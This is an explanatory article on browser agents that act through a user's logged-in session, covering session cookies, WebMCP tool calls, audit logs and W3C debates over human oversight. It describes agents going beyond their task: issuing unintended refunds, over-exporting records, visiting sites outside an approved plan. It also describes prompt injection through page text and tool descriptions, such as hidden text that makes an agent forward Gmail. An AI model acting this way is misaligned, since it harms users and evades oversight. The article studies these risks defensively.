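# Browser agents that act through the user's logged-in session: how session cookies and single sign-on authenticate their actions, and where this fails

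## Session cookies, single sign-on and agents in a logged-in browser

A browser agent is a language-model system that reads web pages and acts in a browser for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent clicks, types and moves between pages until it finishes or gets stuck. Google added one, called auto browse, to Chrome in January 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). It reached paying subscribers on Android phones in the United States in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*) and desktop users in India in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity also offer browser agents.

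Much of what people want from a browser agent requires a login, such as access to their email, travel bookings or last year's receipts. The agent seldom has its own account on those sites, so it works in a browser where the user has already logged in. The browser attaches proof of that login to the agent's requests, and the website treats them as the user's own. This is session inheritance, in which the agent acts through a user's existing login with no credential of its own. How much that login can prove depends on how websites keep track of who has logged in, using a method that dates from the 1990s.

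### How a website remembers a login

HTTP, the protocol that carries requests from browsers to websites, has almost no memory from one request to the next. A server that has just checked a user's password would, without some further device, have no means of connecting that user's next click with the password. Cookies supply the connection. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the internet standard that engineers cite as RFC 6265, gives a short example. The server sends the browser a line that reads `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The browser stores the value, and with each later request to that site it sends back `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. (The IESG (2025), the body that approves internet standards, passed a successor to RFC 6265 in December 2025; it defines the same two header lines.)

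The string need not contain anything about the user. Servers commonly pick an arbitrary value, which Barth calls a session identifier, and keep a table linking it to a record of details such as whose account it is, when the login happened and what is in the basket. A session cookie is therefore a value that the website sets after login and the browser sends back with each request, so that the site can recognise the user. (Browser makers also use the term in a different sense, for any cookie that expires when the browser closes.) Once the cookie exists, a request that carries the right string gets access to the account without the password.

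Session cookies have two properties that matter for agents: they last a long time, and they can be moved between browsers. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session identifier, so a login can still open the account more than a week later, whether or not the user is at the desk. Barth also warns that encrypting and signing a cookie's contents does not stop an attacker from moving the cookie to another browser and using it there. OpenAI addressed the same risk when it closed its Atlas browser in the summer of 2026. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* advises users not to share exported cookie or session files unless they trust the recipient and understand what access the files may give.

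### Whose account, and whether the action is allowed

Authentication establishes whose account a request belongs to, and authorisation decides whether a particular action is permitted. Suppose a woman asks a bank teller to move £9,000 out of a joint account. Her passport shows that she is one of the two account holders, which authenticates her, but the teller must still check whether the account needs both signatures for a sum of that size.

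A session cookie tells the server which user is making a request. Websites also have rules about what an identified user may do, and many ask for the password again before changing it or sending a large payment. For most actions, though, the only rule is that account owners may do as they like with their own accounts, so once the server has matched the cookie to an account, it has little left to check. The cookie therefore settles most of the authorisation as well as the authentication. Barth describes cookies in both ways. He writes of servers that use them "to authenticate users", and a few lines later he describes the cookie as the authorisation for the request.

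Those lines come from the standard's section titled "Ambient Authority". Ambient authority attaches to a request automatically, no matter who chose the request. Barth was concerned with requests that other websites cause. A page on one site can contain a form that submits to a second site. When the form is submitted, the browser adds the user's cookie for the second site, even though the first site cannot read that cookie. The first site therefore chooses the address of a request that carries the user's authority. Barth traces several known attacks to this separation of address and authority, including the confused deputy, in which a program uses one party's authority on a target that someone else picked.

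Barth suggested putting the secret in the web address instead of in a cookie, so that anyone who can give the address of a resource also has permission to use it. Shared documents often work this way. Each has a long random link, and only people with that link can open it. Barth did not claim that this would solve every problem, and web logins mostly kept using cookies.

In 2011 the party that might choose a request in the user's place was a hostile website. A browser agent also chooses requests in the user's place, but with the user's permission. The agent does not need to read the session cookie, which a site can mark as unreadable to scripts in the page. When the agent clicks, the browser sends the cookie with the request.

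### One login for many applications

Single sign-on lets a user log in once and use many sites. A company or university runs an identity provider, a service that checks who users are and confirms their identity to applications. An employee signs in there with her password and perhaps a code from her phone, and the identity provider sets a session cookie. When she later opens the payroll system, which has no cookie for her yet, it sends her browser to the identity provider. The identity provider recognises its cookie and sends the browser back with a signed statement of who she is. The payroll system accepts the statement and sets its own session cookie. She may see only a brief flicker of the page. Each application keeps a separate session, but all of these sessions result from the same login. An agent in her browser can set off the same exchange by opening a link to an application she has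 not used for months.

### How an agent gets into the session

Products differ in where the agent sits relative to the browser, and this decides which cookies are within its reach.

Some agents are built into the browser. With auto browse in Chrome, a model in Google's data centres chooses the steps, while the clicks and keystrokes happen on the user's machine, in a tab that Chrome marks with an icon. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the feature can access the same sites as the user, "including sites you're signed into". Google adds that it confines the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task. Where that limit holds, it comes from Chrome, because the cookies would work just as well on the other sites. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot and Perplexity's Comet also have built-in agents. Comet is a complete browser built on Chromium, the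 open-source code that underlies Chrome. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter post of May 2026, Samsung now ships Comet on its Galaxy S26 phones.

Anthropic has no browser of its own but offers Claude in Chrome, an extension that users add to their existing browser. It reads the open tab and acts in any service the user has logged into. According to AI Central, it has been downloaded more than seven million times. To a website, the extension differs little from an agent built into the browser, because its requests come from the same browser with the same cookies.

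An agent can also run as a separate program that sends commands to the browser. Whether it inherits any logins then depends on which browser profile it controls. A profile is one user's stored cookies, history and passwords, and a new profile contains no logins. OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app has its own browser, where the user signs in to each website when prompted. According to OpenAI, the app may suggest Chrome instead when an extension for Codex, the company's coding agent, can use an existing session there. Google's Gemini Spark, an assistant that carries out longer tasks, also connects to the user's own Chrome, after Chrome has asked for permission on that device.

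The remaining option is a remote browser, which runs on the company's computers. Either the user takes control of the remote window and signs in, or someone copies the user's cookies into the remote browser, which works for the reason Barth gave. Google takes the first approach with Spark, which can use a remote browser that Google describes as a new and separate instance. When a site in that browser requires a login, the task stops until the user steps in. If the user closes the laptop while Spark is working in the local browser, Spark may continue the task remotely. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Work mode a cloud browser in July 2026, as Android Authority reported.

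An agent in the user's own browser starts with every login that is still active, including those the task doesn't need, while an agent in a new remote browser starts with none. AI Central observes that Comet, Claude in Chrome and the Codex extension differ in form and audience but all put the agent inside the user's sessions. The post is a hostile opinion piece, but the vendors' own help pages confirm this point.

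The available browser agents change quickly. Google shut down Project Mariner, an agent that worked from screenshots of the page, on 4 May 2026 and moved its technology into other Gemini products, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner*. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the last day for Atlas, about thirty days after announcing the closure, and directed users to its desktop app and Chrome extension. Atlas still appears in much of the security research on browser agents. In early August, SC Media covered a set of attacks at the Black Hat conference that were tested on Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension, Edge with Copilot and Chrome with Gemini.

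### Tool calls and WebMCP

Most of these agents operate pages designed for people. The agent takes a screenshot or reads the page's structure, works out what each control is for, and imitates a click. A renamed button or an unusual date picker can cause mistakes. A tool call avoids this guesswork. It is a structured request in which the agent names a function and supplies the values it needs, and ordinary program code then runs the function.

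Agents already call tools on servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools. WebMCP is a proposed browser interface that lets a web page offer its own tools to agents as JavaScript functions. The W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is not a W3C standard. Google Chrome Labs' demonstration site, also called *WebMCP*, uses a booking page as an example. The page registers a tool named `bookSlot`, with a description ("Reserve a 30-minute consultation") and a list of required values: a date, a time, a name and an email address. If the user wants Tuesday at two o'clock, the agent sends the tool's name and those four values, and the page's code makes the booking.

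The call contains a name and an email address, but nothing in it proves that they are the user's. If the site needs proof, it relies on the session. An unofficial guide, also titled *WebMCP*, says that the browser receives the call and runs the page's function inside the page, with the user's session and state. OpenAI says that "site tools", its name for the feature in ChatGPT, likewise use the open page, its current state and the signed-in session. Developers therefore don't need to build a second login system for agents, whereas MCP servers and similar back ends require them to rebuild the user's login on the server. WebMCP improves the interface for agents without changing the credential they use.

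WebMCP went from an early preview to use in live shops within 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Chrome's early preview began on 10 February and its origin trial on 9 June. An origin trial is a limited release in which websites sign up to test a feature on real visitors. In August, Shopify added ten tools to every storefront that uses its standard template system, and on 25 August OpenAI added site tools to the browser in its desktop app. Shopify's checkout tool takes customers to the payment page, where they complete the purchase themselves. Edge also has an origin trial, and the unofficial guide lists Firefox and Safari as still discussing their positions. Google (2026) describes the interface as primarily for a browser on the user's own machine with a person in the loop, but says it may also run in a browser with no visible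 window.

### Instructions from the page, and authority passed on

A language model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, the agent follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The text may be invisible to a person. Google's help page gives the example of a malicious instruction that makes the agent send the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user's knowledge. The attacker does not need to steal a session cookie, because the agent is already working in a browser that holds it.

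Whether tools make this better is disputed, even within Google. The Chrome Labs demonstration presents WebMCP as more secure than reading the page, which it describes as vulnerable to prompt injection. But a tool's description is also text from the page that the model reads, and Chrome's developer guidance lists malicious tool descriptions and contaminated tool results as ways to inject instructions, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser* notes.

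Delegation means passing on authority for a task, ideally less authority than the giver holds. A user who tells a browser agent to buy one train ticket intends to authorise only that purchase, and the agent may in turn hand part of the job to another agent. The session cookie doesn't record that limit. When the agent buys the ticket, the browser sends the railway's website the same cookie it would send if the user were changing the delivery address or closing the account.

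## What the website receives when an agent calls a tool

Suppose an online shop's support team works in a web application at `support.example`. Ines, who is on the team, logged in this morning, and a customer has just written to her about a lamp that arrived broken. She can submit the refund form herself, or she can tell the agent in her browser to refund the customer. If the page offers a refund tool, the agent can call it. This example resembles one in Chrome's documentation, in which a customer support form becomes a tool (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Declarative API*).

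### From the tool to the request

The page registers the refund tool in the same way as the `bookSlot` tool described earlier. In the code that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document, the list of values is called the input schema and also gives each value's type, and a function called `execute` does the work. The shop's developer might write this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
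  name: 'request_refund',
  description: 'Refund a customer for one order.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      order:  { type: 'string' },
      amount: { type: 'number', description: 'Amount in pounds' },
      reason: { type: 'string' }
    },
    required: ['order', 'amount', 'reason']
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (refund) => sendRefund(refund)
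});

refundButton.addEventListener('click', () => sendRefund(readForm()));
```

The last line is the code behind the ordinary refund button. It reads the form and calls `sendRefund`, the same function that the tool calls.

The agent's model receives the tool's name, description and schema along with Ines's instruction. It picks `request_refund` and fills in an order number, an amount and a reason. In March 2026 the W3C group that drafts WebMCP resolved that the browser should check such values against the schema, according to the minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). That check would catch an amount written as a word, but not a refund of £480 to a customer who had paid £48, since both are numbers.

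The browser then runs `execute` inside the page, and `sendRefund` sends the request with `fetch()`, the standard function that a page's code uses to contact a server. Klepper and Beaufort call `fetch()` from `execute` in one of their examples. When the page and the server share an origin (the same protocol, domain and port), `fetch()` includes cookies by default, so the browser adds Ines's session cookie. The server looks up the session, finds Ines's account, checks that support staff may issue refunds, and refunds the customer. It then replies to the page's function, which returns a short text to the agent, such as "Refund issued".

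### The HTTP request

When Ines presses the button, the server receives something like this:

```http
POST /api/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: support.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
Origin: https://support.example
Sec-Fetch-Site: same-origin
X-CSRF-Token: 8c1f0b7e
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ...
Content-Type: application/json

{"order":"A-20417","amount":48,"reason":"Arrived damaged"}
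```

When the agent calls the tool with the same three values, the server receives an identical request, because the same function in the same page produces it and the same browser sends it.

Two of these lines let the server catch requests that the user did not intend, including the cross-site form attack that Barth described. The browser sets `Origin` to the site whose page made the request, and a page's script cannot change it. `X-CSRF-Token` is an anti-forgery token, a secret value that the server places in its own page and checks for in the request. Another website cannot read the token, so it cannot send it. The table compares the attack with the two legitimate cases.

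| Line | Ines presses the button | The agent calls the tool | A hostile site submits a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Cookie` | Ines's session | Ines's session | Ines's session, unless the shop has barred the cookie from requests that other sites start |
| `Origin` | `https://support.example` | `https://support.example` | The hostile site |
| `X-CSRF-Token` | Correct | Correct | Missing or wrong |
| `User-Agent` | Ines's browser | Ines's browser | Ines's browser |
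| Refund details | Ines's values | The model's values | The attacker's values |

The server can use the second or third line to reject the hostile form, but not the agent's request, which did come from the shop's own page. Anti-forgery checks establish which site a request came from. For most of the web's history, that was also good evidence of what the user intended, because nearly every click on an honest page came from the user.

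The `Sec-Fetch-User` header comes closer to recording a click. Browsers add it when a user's click or key press loads a new page, but leave it off background requests such as this one, whoever starts them. Even for a form that loads a new page, a missing header would be poor evidence of an agent, since ordinary scripts also move users from page to page.

The shop's developer could make the two requests differ. The `execute` function might add a header, or send agents' refund requests to a separate address. The server would then receive a label that the developer chose to attach.

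### What the server can infer

The server can verify that the session is valid and belongs to Ines, and that the sender had a token from the shop's page. The request probably came from her browser, but a program with a copy of her cookie could load the page, collect the token and set any `Origin` value. The server can also compare the refund with its own records and reject it if it exceeds what the customer spent.

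The rest of the story is missing. The same request could come from any of these situations:

- Ines read the ticket, decided on £48 and pressed the button.
- Ines told the agent to refund the lamp and watched while it looked up the price and called the tool.
- Ines told the agent to clear the morning's tickets and went to lunch.
- Ines asked only for a summary of the ticket, and the customer's message contained text that led the agent to issue a refund.

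Ines chose the refund herself in the first case and asked for it in the second. In the third, her instruction was so broad that it is unclear whether she meant this refund, and nobody was watching. In the fourth, she didn't want a refund. Her instruction went to the agent, and perhaps to a model in the vendor's data centre, but none of it reached the shop.

A page's script can look for indirect signs of an agent, such as a form completed in a fraction of a second or without any mouse movement. But password managers also fill in forms quickly, and some people work from the keyboard. Okta's post *Are you AI-ready?* says that agentic browsers' actions look normal to a company's systems, with valid tokens and correct headers. Okta sells identity software, including a product to address this problem, but the refund request supports its description.

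The missing information matters most where a site has relied on its users' judgment. InfoQ (2026) warns that when a user can reach a page but a business rule applies at a later step, a browser agent can expose a permission gap that human judgment had masked. For example, the shop may require a supervisor to approve any refund above £200. If that rule is only in the staff handbook, Ines follows it because she has read it. She has never tried to refund £900, so nobody has noticed that the server would accept it from her session. An agent that has seen only the page may try. InfoQ reports that early adopters found agents still needed accurate information about policies, eligibility, exceptions and when to escalate. The developer could put the rule in the tool's description, but the model might overlook it. A check on the server would stop the £900 refund whether Ines or the agent requested it.

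### Signals inside the page

WebMCP gives the page some signs that an agent is acting. The clearest is for tools made from HTML forms. A developer adds the attributes `toolname` and `tooldescription` to an existing form, and the browser presents the form to agents as a tool. When an agent calls it, the browser fills in the fields where the user can see them. By default, the user must then press Submit. *WebMCP declarative API*, the group's explanation of the design, adds that the agent should tell the user to check the form first. If the developer has added the attribute `toolautosubmit`, the browser submits the form without waiting for the user to press Submit.

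Submitting a form makes the browser create a submit event, an object that the page's code can inspect. WebMCP adds a field to this event called `agentInvoked`, which Klepper and Beaufort describe as true whenever an AI agent triggers the form. The *WebMCP declarative API* document defines the field as a read-only true-or-false value, so it doesn't identify the agent or describe the task.

The submit event exists only in the browser's memory. If the page's code ignores `agentInvoked`, the browser sends the form's ordinary fields and the flag disappears. To get it to the server, the developer has to copy it into the request, for instance through a hidden field in the form:

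```js
form.addEventListener('submit', (event) => {
  form.elements.invokedBy.value =
    event.agentInvoked ? 'agent' : 'unmarked';
});
```

The second value is "unmarked" because a flag set to false is weak evidence that a person acted. The flag belongs to the tool interface, so if an agent ignores the tool and imitates a click on the button, that click should look like any other. Forms that an agent fills in and a user submits are also hard to classify. The Angular Team, which develops a widely used framework for building web pages, complained in early feedback that `agentInvoked` shows an AI's involvement only when the form is submitted, and not when the agent fills it in without `toolautosubmit`. The team also found that filling in the form triggered none of the events Angular normally uses to detect changes, so their forms ignored the agent's input.

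A second signal, the `toolactivated` event, should fill part of this gap. According to Klepper and Beaufort, the browser sends it once the form's fields are filled in, and sends another event if the user cancels. But the Angular Team saw `toolactivated` arrive only after submission. A page detects these events only if it listens on the right object and for the right names, and these details were still changing in 2026. Chrome's documentation places the events on the browser window and calls the second one `toolcancel`, while the W3C group resolved in March to place them on WebMCP's own object and call the second one `toolcanceled`.

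For tools written in JavaScript, such as `request_refund`, the page needs no flag, because `execute` runs only when something calls the tool. But the caller may not be the browser's agent. Klepper and Beaufort document a function, `executeTool()`, that lets the page's own scripts run a tool. The W3C group added it so that agents other than the browser's could use it. The shop's page might have its own chat assistant, for example. `execute` receives the input values and a signal for cancelling the work, and neither shows whether the shop's assistant or Ines's browser agent made the call.

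The annotations in the refund tool's code send information the other way, from the page to the agent. `consequentialHint: true` marks an action as significant or hard to undo. In its security advice to websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends the hint for travel bookings and money transfers, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user to confirm. In its companion advice to agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends requesting confirmation as needed and assuming that a tool changes something unless it is clearly marked as read-only. `execute` runs in the same way whether Ines approved the action or her agent never asked her. The shop therefore has no evidence of her approval unless its page asks her separately and records the answer.

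All of these signals pass through code on the user's machine. Ines could open the browser's developer tools and send a refund marked "agent", perhaps so that she could blame the agent for it later. A malicious extension could remove the mark. The marks are good enough for counting how often agents use the refund tool, or for showing an honest user a different confirmation page. They are poor evidence in a dispute because the people who have a reason to falsify them can do so.

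### Developers ask which agents are visiting

Website developers have asked for more information than they can now get from the page. At the W3C group's meeting on 20 August 2026, Yoav Weiss raised real-user measurement, which means collecting data on how a site performs for its actual visitors. According to the minutes, in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), he wanted sites to be able to find out whether their WebMCP tools work well at scale and whether users achieved what they were trying to do. He said that page events could supply some of the data, but that developers also need to know which agents their users have so that they can test with them.

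Weiss suggested something like the refund request's `User-Agent` line, which gives the browser's name and version. Dominic Farolino, one of the specification's editors, preferred a broader mechanism outside WebMCP that would let a site register an address to receive reports on how well agents had served their users. The group made no decision and continued the discussion in writing.

Either idea would help a developer who wants to know why one vendor's agent keeps failing at the date picker, but neither would do much to explain the refund. Sites have long treated the `User-Agent` line as an unverified claim, because any program can put any text in it. Even if the line truthfully named Ines's agent, it would not include her instruction. The minutes describe the information sent to the reporting address as "disconnected from session", and developers would have to build their own system to collect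 it. These reports could show that one visitor in ten uses a particular agent, but not whether that agent issued the refund for order A-20417.

Some companies want to choose which agents may call their tools. According to the W3C minutes of the 19 February meeting, the group discussed an "agent allowlist" that Alex Nahas had proposed. A company might want its own browser extension to use the tools in its internal web applications, while keeping the agents built into browsers from using them. Nahas said that companies had compliance reasons for this. Farolino asked how enforceable the allowlist would be, since the code on both sides runs as part of the same page and the browser's usual barriers between sites do not apply. Reilly Grant asked whether companies could set this as a policy in the browser instead.

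Two weeks later the W3C group postponed the idea. Khushal Sagar, another editor, said it seemed premature to decide which tools should go to which agents. Farolino planned a single list of tools for all agents, designed so that filters could be added later. At the same meeting, Kryspin Ziemski pointed out that an agent belonging to the page cannot know what the browser's agent has been asked to do. The shop's chat assistant, though on the same page, would know no more about Ines's instruction than the server does.

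### Logs and responsibility

Servers keep logs so that somebody can later work out what happened. If Ines issues one refund by hand and her agent issues another, the shop's log might read:

```text
14:02:11  user=ines  action=refund.create  order=A-20417  amount=48   ok
14:09:37  user=ines  action=refund.create  order=A-20533  amount=480  ok
```

Suppose the second customer had paid £480 for ten lamps and only one was broken. The shop's auditor reads in the log that Ines refunded all ten. Ines says she asked her agent to refund the broken lamp. The log doesn't show what she asked for, but the shop still has to decide whether to retrain Ines, restrict the agent or correct the tool's description.

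Nahas identified this problem before any browser supported WebMCP. He built MCP-B, a browser extension that let agents call tools on web pages, and the W3C group credits his prototype as one of the starting points of its draft. Nahas (2025), in *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, lists eight problems with the approach. One is that MCP-B records agents' actions under the same scope as the user's own access, so the audit trail cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. He raises this again under compliance, because laws and regulations often require a clear record of who performed an action. He also writes that the approach amounts to "backdooring apps" with the user's session credentials.

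The list was written a year ago about a prototype, and some of it no longer applies. For example, Nahas worried that his extension connected to a page's tools automatically and could carry data from one site to another, but Chrome now hides a page's tools from other sites by default. The complaint about logs still applies because it results from the agent sharing the user's session, which also happens with WebMCP. The later section on credentials discusses Nahas's proposal to give agents tokens that record both the user and the agent.

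The agent's vendor may also keep the conversation in which Ines gave her instruction, and the user's Chrome history marks the pages that the auto browse feature visited. If Ines is willing to share these records, the auditor may be able to match their times to the log, which would probably settle an honest disagreement within the shop. A bank that suspects a customer of lying about a payment is in a weaker position, because the customer and the vendor hold the records.

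### Rehearsal, an agent on its maker's own site

Playtech.ro's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, a Romanian article based on a report in The Hacker News, describes Rehearsal, an agent in the security company Token's own platform. Rehearsal answers questions by carrying out the steps in the user's browser, where it opens pages, applies filters and fills in forms. Token found that the agent broke three of the security principles the company considered essential. The agent had the user's identity and access, and nothing clearly distinguished its actions from a person's.

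Token changed both the agent and the platform. While Rehearsal works, the platform dims and locks its interface to show the user that the agent has control. Token logs every action the agent takes, including those that the platform blocks. It also gives Rehearsal fewer rights than the user has. The agent can read dashboards but not edit them, and cannot save anything without the user's approval. The agent leaves fields for secret data empty and does not send requests that the platform has refused.

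These measures would have helped with Ines's ten lamps. A log entry that named the agent would have supported her account of what happened, and a rule that the agent could prepare refunds but not issue them would have let her see the £480 before it was refunded. Logging blocked actions is also useful, because an agent that keeps trying to edit a dashboard has misunderstood its task or is following somebody else's instructions, and a log of only successful actions would not show those attempts.

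The case comes from a company with an interest in the problem, and it describes what Token built without testing how well the restrictions hold against an attacker. It does show that a site can treat an agent differently from its user when the same company writes both the agent and the site. Most sites have no such arrangement with the agents that visit them. Playtech.ro gives the example of an outside agent in a company's customer database or cloud console. The application cannot detect that an agent is operating it, and the agent may not recognize a password field or a button that permanently deletes a record. Token therefore advises companies to ask their software suppliers whether the audit logs distinguish agents from employees, and to require a person's approval, or a further identity check such as a passkey, before payments and deletions.

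## A person directing the agent in real time

The session cookie is most reliable when Ines asks for the refund herself and watches the agent issue it. This is an attended action, meaning that the person who gave the agent the task is present and can see and stop the action. The shop's server still doesn't receive her instruction, but if the shop assumes that Ines wanted the refund because the request came from her account, it will be right.

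That assumption depends on five conditions: the person who logged in is at the browser, she named the action and its target, she can see the action and stop it before it takes effect, one agent does the work in her own browser, and she could have done the same thing by hand.

### The basket and the inbox

Suppose Ines is at home that evening, looking at a kettle on a shop's website. She tells her agent, "Add this to my basket." The agent calls the shop's basket tool or clicks the button, and the kettle appears in the basket at the top of the page. If the agent picked the wrong colour, she can remove the kettle. All five conditions hold, and it is hard to see what a separate credential for the agent would add.

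Now suppose Ines goes upstairs and leaves her laptop open. Her son asks the agent to order a game from the same shop, which has her card on file. The shop receives her cookie and treats the order as hers. This problem predates agents, since he could have clicked through the checkout himself, but the agent lets him place the order with a single request. Sites reduce this risk by asking for the password again before a payment, or by sending the user back to the identity provider to log in again.

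The second condition fails when Ines returns and types "Deal with my inbox." She has a newsletter, a wedding invitation, a plumber's invoice and a complaint from a neighbour. The agent could archive, accept, pay or reply, because her session permits all of these and her instruction doesn't exclude any. If the agent accepts the wedding invitation, it is unclear whether she authorised that. She is sitting in front of the screen, but her presence would amount to authorisation only if she decided about each message as the agent reached it, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Other people also wrote most of the text in that inbox, a problem the next section covers.

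Many requests specify the action but leave some choices to the agent. "Find me a kettle under £40 and put it in my basket" lets the agent choose the kettle within a price limit, and the user can undo a bad choice in a few seconds. Changing "put it in my basket" to "buy it" makes the request riskier because the agent also completes the purchase.

She can undo a change to her basket after she notices it, but an order or an email may be gone by then. Tool calls make the third condition harder to meet. An agent that fills in a form by clicking gives a watchful user some seconds to object, but a tool call can finish before she has seen anything. Matthew Atkinson raised a related point in the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how new proposals would affect the web as a whole. According to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), he said that the WebMCP specification describes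 people and agents collaborating, but that in practice it informs the agent and the user never sees any of it. The kettle appears in the basket, but the tool's description and the values the agent sent need not appear anywhere. Watching is therefore not enough when an action is both quick and hard to undo, and something has to pause the agent first.

The fourth condition is that the work happens where Ines is. If her agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent receives her instructions only as the first one paraphrases them. If the vendor moves her session to a remote browser, the work continues on a machine she may not be watching.

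The last condition concerns more than the site's permissions. In the support application, Ines is allowed to export customer records, and does so perhaps twice a day. With the same permission, an agent could export forty thousand records in an afternoon. Whoever granted the permission probably never considered that, because no employee would export that many by hand. A tool might also call a function that no button on the page offers, in which case nobody has tested what happens when a user like Ines has access to it.

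### The argument for using the session

The case for session inheritance is that browsers already act for their users. Web standards call a browser a "user agent", and browsers have long filled in forms, supplied passwords, translated pages and hidden advertisements inside people's logged-in sessions. Websites have not required separate credentials for these features. On this view, a language model that finds the button for Ines is another part of the software that acts for her.

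Some people depend on such software. For example, someone who cannot use a mouse may use a program that turns spoken commands into clicks. When the TAG first discussed WebMCP, its members gave the example of an agent that could help people book a flight if they have difficulty with calendar controls. If a session covered only what users did by hand, it would exclude these users. If every site could require users to identify the program that produced a click, disabled users would have to reveal their disability to buy a ticket.

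The website's own limits also still apply, because the server checks Ines's permissions whether she or the agent sends the refund. A separate credential could give the agent less authority than she has. That would be useful for the inbox, but it would make little difference when the agent is only adding a kettle to a basket while she watches.

Small shops and parish councils are also unlikely to have built an interface where an agent could present its own credentials. If the agent cannot use the session, the user must either do the job by hand or give the agent her password. Sharing the password is worse than lending the session, because the agent's maker then has to store a password that can open new sessions long after the task is over.

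Dominic Farolino, the WebMCP editor, made a version of this argument to the TAG in August 2026. He said that agents already use the web for their users, including through ordinary HTML forms. They can read a user's email and then type personal details into the wrong site, and no interface that a web page calls can prevent that. He wanted the group to judge WebMCP separately from those dangers, which would exist without it. Atkinson replied that building WebMCP into the web would bring agents into the platform itself, so the standard ought to improve on the current situation. Lola Odelola added that the W3C shouldn't standardise an industry practice merely because it exists.

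Farolino is right that the website's code runs too late to determine what the user wanted. But his argument leaves the website dependent on the companies that make the agent and the browser. If either skips a safeguard, the shop will receive the same cookie and the same refund request as before.

### How the WebMCP group drew the line

At a meeting of the W3C group that drafts WebMCP on 18 September 2025, the chair, Anssi Kostiainen, distinguished between automation with no human in the loop, where nobody oversees the work and can intervene, and uses where a user and an agent share the page's interface. The group chose the second kind. The resolution in the W3C minutes reads: "WebMCP focuses on human in the loop use cases initially."

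Alex Nahas, who built the MCP-B prototype, supported the decision. He noted that many products already automated browsers by reading the screen and clicking, and said the group could come back to automation once it had worked out how to make it secure. At the same meeting, the group unanimously supported a new charter, which took effect a week later. Kostiainen quoted its condition that extensions to WebMCP must suit work with a human in the loop, in which the user can see what is happening and stays in control. According to technical notes published by a W3C Community Group, the designers left out headless browsing (running a browser with no visible window), fully autonomous agents, and the replacement of connections that agents already make directly to a company's servers.

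These decisions describe the use the designers had in mind, but no browser checks each tool call against them. In May 2026, Google (2026) told developers that WebMCP had no support for calling tools in a headless state. By October, Google had softened this to "may be possible". Farolino had explained to the TAG in August that another program can drive the browser, which then calls the page's tools, and that nobody can verify from the interface whether a human is driving. He called that a decision for each product and said the group was mostly treating human and programmatic control the same. The word "initially" in the resolution leaves the group free to go further, and there is already pressure to support unattended use.

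The TAG had not settled its own view by 21 September 2026. Christian Liebel, who likes the proposal, recommended that the TAG record a lack of consensus. Marcos Cáceres said that the permission layer was still missing and that the people working on WebMCP knew it. He had earlier told the TAG that the WebKit project, which develops the browser engine behind Apple's Safari, was strongly opposed. Another reviewer, Heather, complained in July that the proposal passed over several tricky authorisation cases, including fully autonomous agents and the range of arrangements short of full autonomy. A user who checks on the agent every few minutes falls within that range, and neither the resolution nor the charter specifies whether she counts as being in the loop.

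### Presence and attention

A person can sit in front of a browser without checking what the agent does. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, describes how this happens with Anthropic's extension. In its restrictive mode, the agent proposes a plan, lists the websites it expects to visit, and waits for the user's approval. Borah says that users who see enough of these requests switch to the permissive mode, which removes this check. He also reports a test in which the user did everything right and no attacker was involved, but the agent still went to a site that wasn't listed in the plan the user had approved.

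Borah, who works for Akto, a company that sells security for AI agents, explains how approval can fail but gives no figures for how many users switch modes or how many requests they approve unread. Users may stop reading requests because bad ones are rare and checking each one takes time. Suppose Ines's agent asks her to approve fifty actions a day, and one in a thousand is wrong. She will see a bad request about once in twenty working days, after approving nearly a thousand good ones. Reading each request properly for ten seconds would take her more than eight minutes a day. Most people would stop within a week, which would be sensible given the requests they had seen.

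An agent maker can respond by having the agent ask the user less often and choose better when to ask. Google (2026) advises agent developers to use a "critic", a second model that compares a planned tool call with what the user asked for. The critic typically doesn't see the page content that might have misled the first model. If Ines asked for a summary and the agent is about to issue a refund, the critic can block the call or ask her about it. She then gets occasional questions about unexpected actions instead of many routine ones. The critic is also a language model and will miss some cases, so Google lists it among the safeguards that work only with some probability.

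Google puts user confirmation in the other group, with the "deterministic" safeguards, which it describes as precisely reproducible. That is true of the dialog, since a program can make it appear before every payment, but no program can guarantee that Ines reads it.

### How a confirmation works

Suppose the kettle is in the basket and Ines tells the agent to buy it. The agent prepares a call to the shop's purchase tool. Some program has to pause the call and ask her to confirm it before it runs. That program could belong to the agent's vendor, the browser or the shop, and each has access to different information.

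| Who draws the prompt | What it can show Ines | How it can mislead or fail | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its side panel | Her original request and the planned call | The model may describe the call wrongly | Nothing |
| The browser, outside the page | The site's address, the tool's name and the values | The tool's name and description may not match its effect | Nothing, unless the browser tells the page |
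| The shop, in its page | The items, delivery address and total from its own records | The agent may press the button itself | That somebody or something confirmed in Ines's session |

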